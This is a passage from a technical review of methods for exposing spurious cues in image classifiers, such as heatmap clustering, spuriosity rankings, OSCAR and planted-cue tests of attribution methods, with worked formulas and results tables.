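3. Link each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most similar to it. The link wᵢⱼ is 1 if either of heatmaps *i* and *j* is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of pictures, which is about 7 for 1,000 pictures.

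4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W. W contains the links, and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. If the groups are weakly connected, some eigenvalues are close to zero instead, and a large gap separates them from the rest.

5. Use the eigenvectors to assign the heatmaps to groups, and show the groups to a person.

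For example, suppose three heatmaps highlight a horse and three highlight a tag, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros show that there are two groups. If one horse heatmap is also linked to one tag heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now only one zero, but the gap between 0.44 and 3 still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 is positive for one group and negative for the other, so its signs show which group each heatmap belongs to.

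The researchers rescaled L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures. They ranked the classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, and "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier. That classifier's horse heatmaps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group.

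Clustering the pictures themselves did not separate those with tags, because the tag covers very few pixels. Clustering the heatmaps worked better because they leave out most of what the classifier ignores. But the researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows only that SpRAy can find a known cue.

A person still has to recognise that a group of heatmaps is suspicious. Rare cues are also harder to find this way. With *k* = 7, if a cue appears in only five pictures, their heatmaps cannot form a separate group, because each must be linked to at least three heatmaps outside it.

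### The padding around aeroplanes

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a cue they had missed when they read the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the empty space around rectangular photographs by repeating the edge pixels. For a plane in the sky, this usually produced plain blue strips. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders.

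To test this, they filled the space in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the network's aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes, and random noise lowered it most. Plain sky blue lowered it less than random colours or cropping the picture to a square did. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score, and raised it more at the top and bottom than at the sides.

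These tests show that the network used the padding, but they measured changes in its score, not how many of its decisions depended on the padding. The network mostly relied on the aeroplane itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also used hand-drawn boxes around the objects to calculate the ratio of average relevance outside the object to average relevance inside it. This ratio was low for aeroplanes, so a reviewer who looked only at it would probably have missed the padding.

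Another comparison shows why grouping pictures by their content is not enough. Both classifiers recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but the network did not seem to rely on the hurdles, since its heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which may have made the horse easier to recognise. Editing out the hurdles would directly test whether the classifiers relied on them.

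### X-rays from different hospitals

Medical images can contain similar cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known cases. One is the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which recognised the hospital (Zech and colleagues, 2018). The other involves COVID-19 classifiers that could use text on the image, such as the letter marking the patient's left or right side (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021).

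Testing the pneumonia model at new hospitals, which requires no heatmaps, revealed a drop in performance. The drop is strong evidence that something the model learned does not carry over, but it doesn't identify the cue. A heatmap can point to a metal token or a letter, but it can't show how much accuracy the model would lose at another hospital.

A model can appear to diagnose a disease when it only recognises the hospital. Suppose two hospitals each provide 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia, but only 2% at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital will give every patient at the first a higher risk than any patient at the second. On the combined data, its AUC is 0.76, because most patients with pneumonia are at the first hospital and most without it are at the second. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

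Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital would expose this model without any outside data. The separate figures would reveal less about a model that also recognises signs of pneumonia, since it would do better than chance in both hospitals. They might also not reveal a cue that works within one hospital, such as a portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients.

Some cues may be impossible for a person to see. Achara and colleagues cite research in which models predicted patients' race from medical images even though experts could see no sign of it. Inspecting heatmaps or clusters of heatmaps may not reveal such cues, because even a reviewer who looks at the right region will not recognise them.

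### Labelling a network's internal features

Another approach starts from the network's internal features, which are units in one of its last layers that each respond to some pattern in the image. Singla and Feizi developed this approach in the Salient ImageNet project. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended it from 232 of ImageNet's classes to all 1,000.

The procedure begins with an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to fool it. Its internal features tend to correspond to patterns people can recognise. For each class, software selects the five features that contribute most to the class score, based on how strongly they respond and how much weight the last layer gives them. For each feature, a person then looks at the five images of that class that activate it most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to strengthen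 the pattern. The person labels the feature "core" if it is part of the object, or "spurious" if it is not.

This produced 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature. The annotators labelled 630 of them as spurious, across 357 classes. The same feature could get different labels in different classes, so one that responds to flowers was core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. In a follow-up check, the heatmaps for 95.3% of the pairs highlighted the same pattern in other pictures that strongly activated the feature.

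Moayeri and colleagues used the labels to sort each class by "spuriosity", a measure of how strongly its spurious cues are present in a picture:

spuriosity of picture x = average over the class's spurious features i of [ rᵢ(x) − μᵢ ] / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the response of feature *i* to the picture, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses within the class. Otter pictures with a lot of water had high spuriosity, and those of otters on land had low spuriosity. Nobody has to think of water in advance, but a person has to recognise it once the software has selected the feature.

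Reviewers can then measure a model's "spurious gap", its accuracy on the pictures with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on those with the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues took ten pictures from each end of each class. All 89 models they tested did worse overall on the low-spuriosity pictures, and the models tended to have large gaps in the same classes. The researchers concluded that the training data influenced this bias much more than the training method did.

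Some classes had a negative gap, meaning models did worse when the spurious cue was present. In these cases, the cue was often more strongly linked to another class, or the picture had the wrong label or contained several objects.

A spurious gap is weaker evidence of reliance than an edit because, as in the hurdle comparison, the pictures can differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose, and any of these could lower accuracy even if the model did not use the water. Moayeri and colleagues chose natural pictures because editing out a cue can produce images unlike anything in the training data. A reviewer could use the gap to choose which cues to investigate, then edit a few pictures to check them.

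The method also depends on the cues one network has learned. If another model uses a pattern not among the five features selected for a class, the ranking won't include it. However, reviewers don't always have to train a new adversarial network. For other datasets, Moayeri and colleagues kept the internal features of the ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer. In a collection of faces, they found a suit and tie as a cue for "male" and the colour pink as a cue for "female".

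### OSCAR and cues for a known attribute

The 2025 paper by Achara and colleagues introduced OSCAR, a method for cues that people may not be able to see. The reviewer chooses a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and OSCAR tests whether the model being checked uses the same parts of the image as a model that predicts that attribute. It compares three models:

- the task model, which is the one under review;
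- an attribute model, trained to predict sex from the same kind of image;
- a baseline model, trained on the original task with data in which sex and the diagnosis are roughly unrelated.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, such as squares in a grid or parts of a brain atlas. For each model and image, it averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the test images, which gives one ranking per model.

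The task and attribute models could have similar rankings simply because both look at the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the baseline ranking can explain. If r_TA, r_TB and r_AB are the correlations between the rankings of the task (T), attribute (A) and baseline (B) models, the partial correlation is

( r_TA − r_TB × r_AB ) / √[ (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²) ]

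For example, if the task and attribute rankings have a correlation of 0.25, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline, their partial correlation is zero, because the baseline accounts for all the similarity. If the task and attribute rankings have a correlation of 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.73. A map can show how much each region contributes to the partial correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had trained on deliberately biased data. In one experiment, the models had to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. The 10,000 training pictures included 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. In another, the models had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in X-rays, and the researchers linked the condition to sex in the same way. The partial correlations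 were between 0.85 and 0.97 for the faces and between 0.76 and 0.92 for the X-rays. A similar experiment on brain scans and Alzheimer's disease gave 0.89.

When the researchers added more of the missing combinations to the training data, the partial correlation fell. When these combinations made up 40% of the data, the correlation was negative for the faces and close to zero for the X-rays. The maps for the biased face models highlighted the lower part of the face, but the contributions for the X-rays were spread across much of the image.

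A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict sex from the task model's internal features. For one type of network trained on the X-rays, the classifier's AUC was 0.92 for the biased model and 0.91 for the baseline. The baseline was much more accurate for the group on which the biased model did worst, so the test could not distinguish a model that contained information about sex from one that relied on it.

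A reviewer can use OSCAR without knowing what the cue looks like or where it is. But they need to choose a particular attribute to test, and they need training images labelled with that attribute and enough data to train two more models. The images also have to be roughly aligned, so that each region shows the same part of the face or body.

With those labels, a reviewer can already measure accuracy separately for blond men, blond women and the other groups, and in these experiments that simpler check also revealed the bias. OSCAR therefore mainly adds evidence about where the cue might be. That evidence is indirect, because two models can use different features of the same region. For example, a hair-colour model and a sex model might both use the hair, one for its colour and the other for its length.

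As a further check, the researchers used the maps to reduce the influence of some regions inside the trained model and increase that of others. For one type of network trained on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. When the researchers moved the maps' values to other places, it averaged 21%, so the location mattered. For the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other, perhaps because the cues were spread out or the fluid was in different places.

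### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR's single map for a dataset can hide cues that appear in different places in different pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a version that keeps the pictures separate.

It uses the same three models but calculates the partial correlation for each picture. This gives every picture a shortcut map, which shows regions that support the similarity between the task and attribute models, and a task map, which shows regions that support the similarity between the task and baseline models. An algorithm sorts the pictures into groups with similar pairs of maps. In the main experiments, the researchers used eight groups and allowed a picture to belong partly to several. SpRAy also groups heatmaps, but its groups can reflect any difference in how a model classifies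 pictures, while these groups are specific to the chosen attribute.

The researchers tested the method with two types of network, ResNet and the vision transformer (ViT), on five datasets in which they had strengthened a link between the label and another attribute. The datasets covered faces, X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different medical centres, and skin lesions from two image collections.

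Some groups had high error rates. In one group of faces, the task model was wrong about nine of the ten most typical pictures. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people. The researchers used half of the test pictures to estimate each group's error rate, then ranked the other half by risk of error. The riskiest 20% contained far more than 20% of the errors, so a reviewer with little time could start there.

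To check whether the maps showed what the models used, the researchers covered an eighth of each picture and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. If a model relies on a shortcut that hurts one subgroup, covering the shortcut should narrow the gap. The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, when they used the group maps to choose which regions to cover. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed.

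| Dataset and network | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| Faces, ViT | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, ViT | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Birds, ResNet | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Birds, ViT | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Tissue, ResNet | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
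| Tissue, ViT | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| Skin lesions, ViT | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Covering the task regions usually widened the gap a lot, which suggests that the task maps found regions the models needed. The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker, because covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases. In one of those, the X-rays with ResNet, covering random regions narrowed it almost as much. For the tissue samples, covering the shortcut regions widened the gap more than covering random regions did.

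Achara and colleagues point out that covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the training data. The shortcut may also remain in the uncovered part. For example, a medical centre's staining or scanner could affect the colour and texture of a whole tissue sample, so covering an eighth of it would leave most of the cue in place.

Changing the strength of features inside the network worked better. The researchers used the group maps to weaken features in shortcut regions and strengthen those in task regions, which narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Randomly rearranged shortcut maps mostly did not help, but the researchers only weakened features in that test, so some of the difference may have come from strengthening the task regions.

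The shortcut maps can also be misread. A region counts as support if both models rank it higher than the baseline would predict or if both rank it lower, so a bright area may be one that both models barely use. The researchers warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

The method tests one attribute at a time, and the reviewer has to choose which one. Achara and colleagues suggest first using slice discovery, which searches for groups of cases with many errors, to find attributes worth testing. But the copyright tag on the horse pictures appeared in both the training and the test data and helped the Fisher vector classifier get those pictures right, so a search for errors might have missed it.

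## Controlled tests of whether explanations expose spurious cues

Heatmaps exposed the copyright tag and the aeroplane padding, but these successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a cue, because cues that nobody finds go unreported. To count the misses, researchers need models already known to rely on a cue.

Researchers can create models that rely on a known spurious cue by planting the cue themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model on the altered data, and then paste the mark onto other images to confirm that the predictions follow it. For comparison, they train a normal model that ignores the mark. They then apply an explanation method to both models, already knowing which one relies on the mark.

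With this design, researchers can test whether a method confirms a cue the reviewer already suspects, whether it reveals one the reviewer doesn't suspect, and whether it gives false alarms when the model ignores the cue. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a method that highlighted every tag in every image would confirm every correct suspicion, but it would also give a false alarm for every model that ignores the tags.

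The drawback is that the cue is artificial. A planted mark often appears on every image of one class and on no others, whereas only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

One early study, from the paper that introduced LIME, is very favourable to explanations. The paper trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

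The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

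| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have turned a guess into a firm diagnosis, but the task was easy. Snow is visible in the pictures, and both mistakes were consistent with the classifier relying on it, so 12 students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. No control group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the pictures may explain part of the change. The students also never judged a good classifier, and explanations might have lowered their trust in that too.

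### Which faults heatmaps reveal

Reviewers may also hope to find faults other than spurious cues. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model and the inputs it received after training. They then tested 15 attribution methods on image classifiers.

In the spurious-cue test, a network learned to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps also highlighted the backgrounds.

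The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They tried two versions of the ideal. In the first, they weighted the background by the method's own heatmap for the same background without an animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. In the second, they gave all the relevance to the background. Thirteen methods then scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score on the first version. Even when researchers know what a model relies on, their verdict on a method can depend on how they define the ideal heatmap.

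The heatmaps were much less useful for the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers reversed 10% of the training labels. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as one from a model trained with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Damaged weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave almost the same heatmaps as before.
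- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs. Many of the heatmaps resembled those from a network trained on clothing.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

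Participants gave a normal model median ratings of 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants rejected it mainly because they saw it name the wrong breeds. They also used the predictions to reject the model with damaged weights and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds.

The model with the spurious background got medians of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that its heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions when they cannot judge the answers themselves. Many medical tasks would be like this for a data scientist, who could not tell from an X-ray whether a diagnosis was wrong.

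### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the bird-and-dog experiment, the researchers knew which part of the picture to check. Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations expose a cue that the reviewer doesn't already know about. They planted three cues, one at a time, each marking a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. The models sorted X-rays of hands into five stages of bone development, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, or photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers used the spurious score to select models that clearly relied on a cue and others that clearly did not.

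They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which resembles a gradient calculation but discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared the heatmaps with SSIM in three ways:

- The known-cue measure compares a faulty model's heatmap for an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
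- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a faulty and a normal model for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because a reviewer who looked only at such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for an image with the cue. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to use the cue. In a variant, the researchers compare the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

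The table gives the results for the tag. Each cell lists the hand X-rays, the knee X-rays and the dog pictures, in that order.

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
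| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

The researchers treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, the heatmaps could usually confirm a suspected tag, but the reviewer has to choose the right heatmap. If the tag marks children before puberty, the reviewer needs the heatmap for the "pre-puberty" class from an image that contains the tag.

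False alarms are a serious problem. On the dog pictures, gradient heatmaps from models that ignored the tag scored 0.76 against the ideal tag-only heatmap, while those from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation had the best known-cue scores and almost always the worst false-alarm scores. Its heatmaps were also among those that barely changed when researchers randomised the upper layers of a network in the 2020 study. Perhaps it highlights conspicuous shapes whether or not the model uses them, which would explain all three results.

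The stripe gave similar results to the tag. For the blur, the known-cue scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so even a reviewer who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it. Another table in the paper's appendix has much higher scores, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. The two sets are hard to reconcile, so the exact figures for the blur are less certain than those for the tag.

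The ideal heatmap is also questionable for a blur. It assumes that the model relies on the blurred area, but a model could detect the blur from the contrast between a sharp hand and its soft surroundings. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the outline of the hand would then get a low score.

In an earlier study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues controlled how much their models depended on particular features and then measured how well attributions reflected this. Adebayo and colleagues report that the study tested visible and invisible cues and found attribution methods ineffective for the invisible ones. The experiments concerned cues that the tester already knew about.

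### Testing concepts and training images instead of pixels

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV as well as heatmaps. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the reviewer supplies. To test a hospital tag, the reviewer collects images with tags and trains a simple classifier on the network's internal values to separate these images from others. This gives a direction that represents the tag inside the network. TCAV then measures whether moving the internal values in that direction raises the class score.

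TCAV detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested these as concepts, but it didn't detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the joints and bones that a radiologist would examine, the scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but a reviewer who doesn't think to test for the tag won't learn from TCAV that a model relies on it.

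Software can also propose the concepts. One method, ACE, does this by dividing images into segments and testing groups of similar ones. The researchers checked whether this kind of segmentation would isolate the planted cues. It separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't isolate the stripe or the blur.

Influence functions instead rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's loss on a particular test image. If the test image contains the tag and the model relies on it, more of the top-ranked training images also contain the tag. The reviewer has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

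A standard quality check for such rankings measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose for the faulty models because the tag linked images of the same class very reliably. A reviewer who trusted the check would therefore have preferred the models that relied on the tag.

### Reading the similarity scores

The cause-for-concern scores don't fully support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. For three of the four methods, the scores are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or slightly more on the researchers' own scale. The faulty models' heatmaps therefore looked different from the normal models', even on images without the tag. Only Guided Backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both.

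A difference wouldn't necessarily help a reviewer, however. Someone who receives a single model has no normal one to compare it with. Two normal models with different random starting weights might also produce different heatmaps. A similarity score of 0.37 would be a strong warning if two normal models scored 0.9 on average, but no warning if they also averaged 0.37. The tables don't give that average.

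SSIM is also an uncertain guide to what people notice. In each small window of the two images, it compares the average brightness (μ), the variance (σ²) and the covariance (σₓᵧ):

SSIM = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For values between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. Suppose two heatmaps have the same average brightness but unrelated patterns, so their covariance is zero. If the values in both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the score is 0.0009 / 0.1809, or 0.005. Rescaling the heatmaps to a standard deviation of 0.001 raises the score to 0.998, although the patterns are still unrelated.

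The 2020 study also shows that heatmaps can be fairly similar by one measure and uncorrelated by another. Adebayo and colleagues gave clothing pictures to a network trained on digits and compared its gradient heatmaps with those from a network trained on clothing. The heatmaps had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels was 0.001.

These objections weaken the claim that the heatmaps contain no trace of an unknown cue. They matter less for the practical claim, which the researchers tested separately, that people don't find the cue.

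### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group, but not the other, that a dog-breed classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

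| Participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had not been told about possible cues did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method. Even among those who knew about possible cues, only the TCAV group rejected a faulty model, with a median of 2.

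Still, the explanations had some effect. Participants who were told nothing gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation. With influential training images, they rated the normal models just as low, so those explanations made them more cautious in general. With SmoothGrad heatmaps and with TCAV, they gave the normal models a 4, so the heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty models in particular. In a hospital, such doubt might be enough if it led somebody to test the model directly, but these participants had to decide from the explanations alone.

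### Explainer Divergence Scores

The similarity scores don't show whether people miss the cue because the explanation lacks the information or because they can't see it there. To address this, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reviewer with a classifier trained to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, and a score of 50% is no better than chance.

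The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest average log-loss any classifier can reach, in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers' classifiers were rarely good enough to reach this limit, so they reported accuracy instead.

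They first used the score to criticise the earlier measures. They made up ideal heatmaps, which highlighted a planted stripe for faulty models and the object for normal ones, and others of pure random noise. The ideal heatmaps should have had a much lower cause-for-concern score than the noise, but they scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. The trained classifier separated the two kinds, with an accuracy of 82% for the ideal heatmaps and 51% for the noise.

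This shows that the older measure can fail, but not that it failed in the experiments on X-rays and dogs. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, while Cardozo and colleagues' random heatmaps are almost identical by nominally the same measure. A difference in scaling, as in the calculation above, could produce this gap.

Cardozo and colleagues ran their main experiments on two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional objects). For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They trained their classifier on 70 of each and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. "Unrelated images" are images that lack the cue and come from classes it didn't mark.

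| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Accuracy was between 68% and 89% with influential training images and between 57% and 74% with extracted concepts, so all the methods carried some information about the fault. The classifier was almost always right when given heatmaps for unrelated 3dshapes images, even though those heatmaps had no obvious sign that a person could have used.

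Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that explanations may work for unknown cues, but they trained their classifier on 70 models with the same cue it had to detect. A reviewer could build such a classifier only by planting the cue, which requires knowing what it is. A more convincing test would train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe and test it on models that rely on a square.

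The near-perfect scores on unrelated images may also arise because models that learn an easy cue differ from normal models in some general way, such as how noisy their gradients are. The classifier could then recognise how a model was trained without knowing what the cue is or where to find it. This would still be a useful warning if it also worked for cues the classifier had never seen.

### Cues that are missing from the inspected image

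A heatmap divides a prediction among the parts of one image, so a cue that isn't in the image has no pixels to highlight. Suppose some images in the scanner example have no tag, which the model treats as *t* = 0. For an untagged image of a patient with a positive sign, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 1.386 to the sign and 0 to the tag. A model that never uses the tag gets the same explanation and makes the same prediction on this image.

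Some methods partly avoid this problem. The plain gradient for the missing tag is still 2.197, because it measures how the model's output would change if the tag changed. On a real image, a similar method might highlight the empty corner where tags usually appear, but the reviewer would then have to guess why that corner matters.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, suggest looking at the training images instead. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. They applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions supporting a class, to a picture of one misclassified sheep. The heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep and gave no hint of the red square.

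Their own method has two steps. It first computes how the network's weights would move if it trained a little more on a given image. The score for a training image is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the test image's:

S = cos( ∇θL(test image), ∇θL(training image) )

Here L is the loss and θ the weights. If S is high, training on one image would also improve the prediction for the other. The second step is to compute how S changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

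Bacha and George illustrate this with a single test picture. They also report that the method gave the square more importance as a larger share of pictures contained it and the network relied on it more. A separate experiment on small photographs gives broader support. They kept only the most important 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

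The comparison with Grad-CAM is not quite fair, since the researchers applied one method to the training pictures and the other to a test picture. Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square in the training pictures. A reviewer could read ordinary heatmaps for the training data, or cluster them with SpRAy. The new method's main advantage is that it starts from a particular mistake and selects which of thousands of training pictures to look at. This would help if a model failed at a hospital that doesn't use tags, provided the reviewer still had the original training data.

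Usually, some held-out images contain the cue, so an ordinary heatmap might show it if the reviewer picks one of those images. If 2% of the images have a tag, a reviewer who inspects 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing no tagged images.

### Flagging unusual reliance on an image or a text

Software can also choose which predictions a person should inspect. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces counterfactual modality attribution for models that receive both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and a written report. The method looks for predictions that depend unusually heavily on either the image or the text.

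It first edits the image and the text until the prediction changes. It then puts the original image or the original text back and records the log-odds of the original prediction, written *v*:

image effect = v(original image only) − v(neither)

text effect = v(original text only) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(original image only) − v(original text only) + v(neither)

For example, suppose the scanner tag is in the image and the clinical sign is in the text. Both are positive in the original case, and the edited case reverses both. The log-odds are −3.583 for the edited case. Restoring only the original image raises them to 0.811, and restoring only the original text raises them to −0.811. The image effect is therefore 4.394, the text effect is 2.772, and the interaction is zero.

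A large image effect can be legitimate, because the image may contain the answer. The method therefore compares each case's three effects with those of a reference population. It ranks cases by their distance from the 25th-nearest reference case and flags the most unusual ones for review. The reviewer can then use the edits to see what changed the prediction.

Hasić and colleagues planted cues in two datasets. One combined handwritten digits with short text records. In 2% of its cases, either a small mark in the corner of the image or a line in the text naming a site revealed the label. The other contained chest X-rays with reports, and 6% of its cases had a hospital marker on the image. The table shows the percentage of test cases that the method flagged at three thresholds. At the 10% threshold, the method flagged a case if that case ranked among the most unusual 10% relative to the reference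 population.

| Test cases | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no cue | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, image cue | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text cue | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no cue | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
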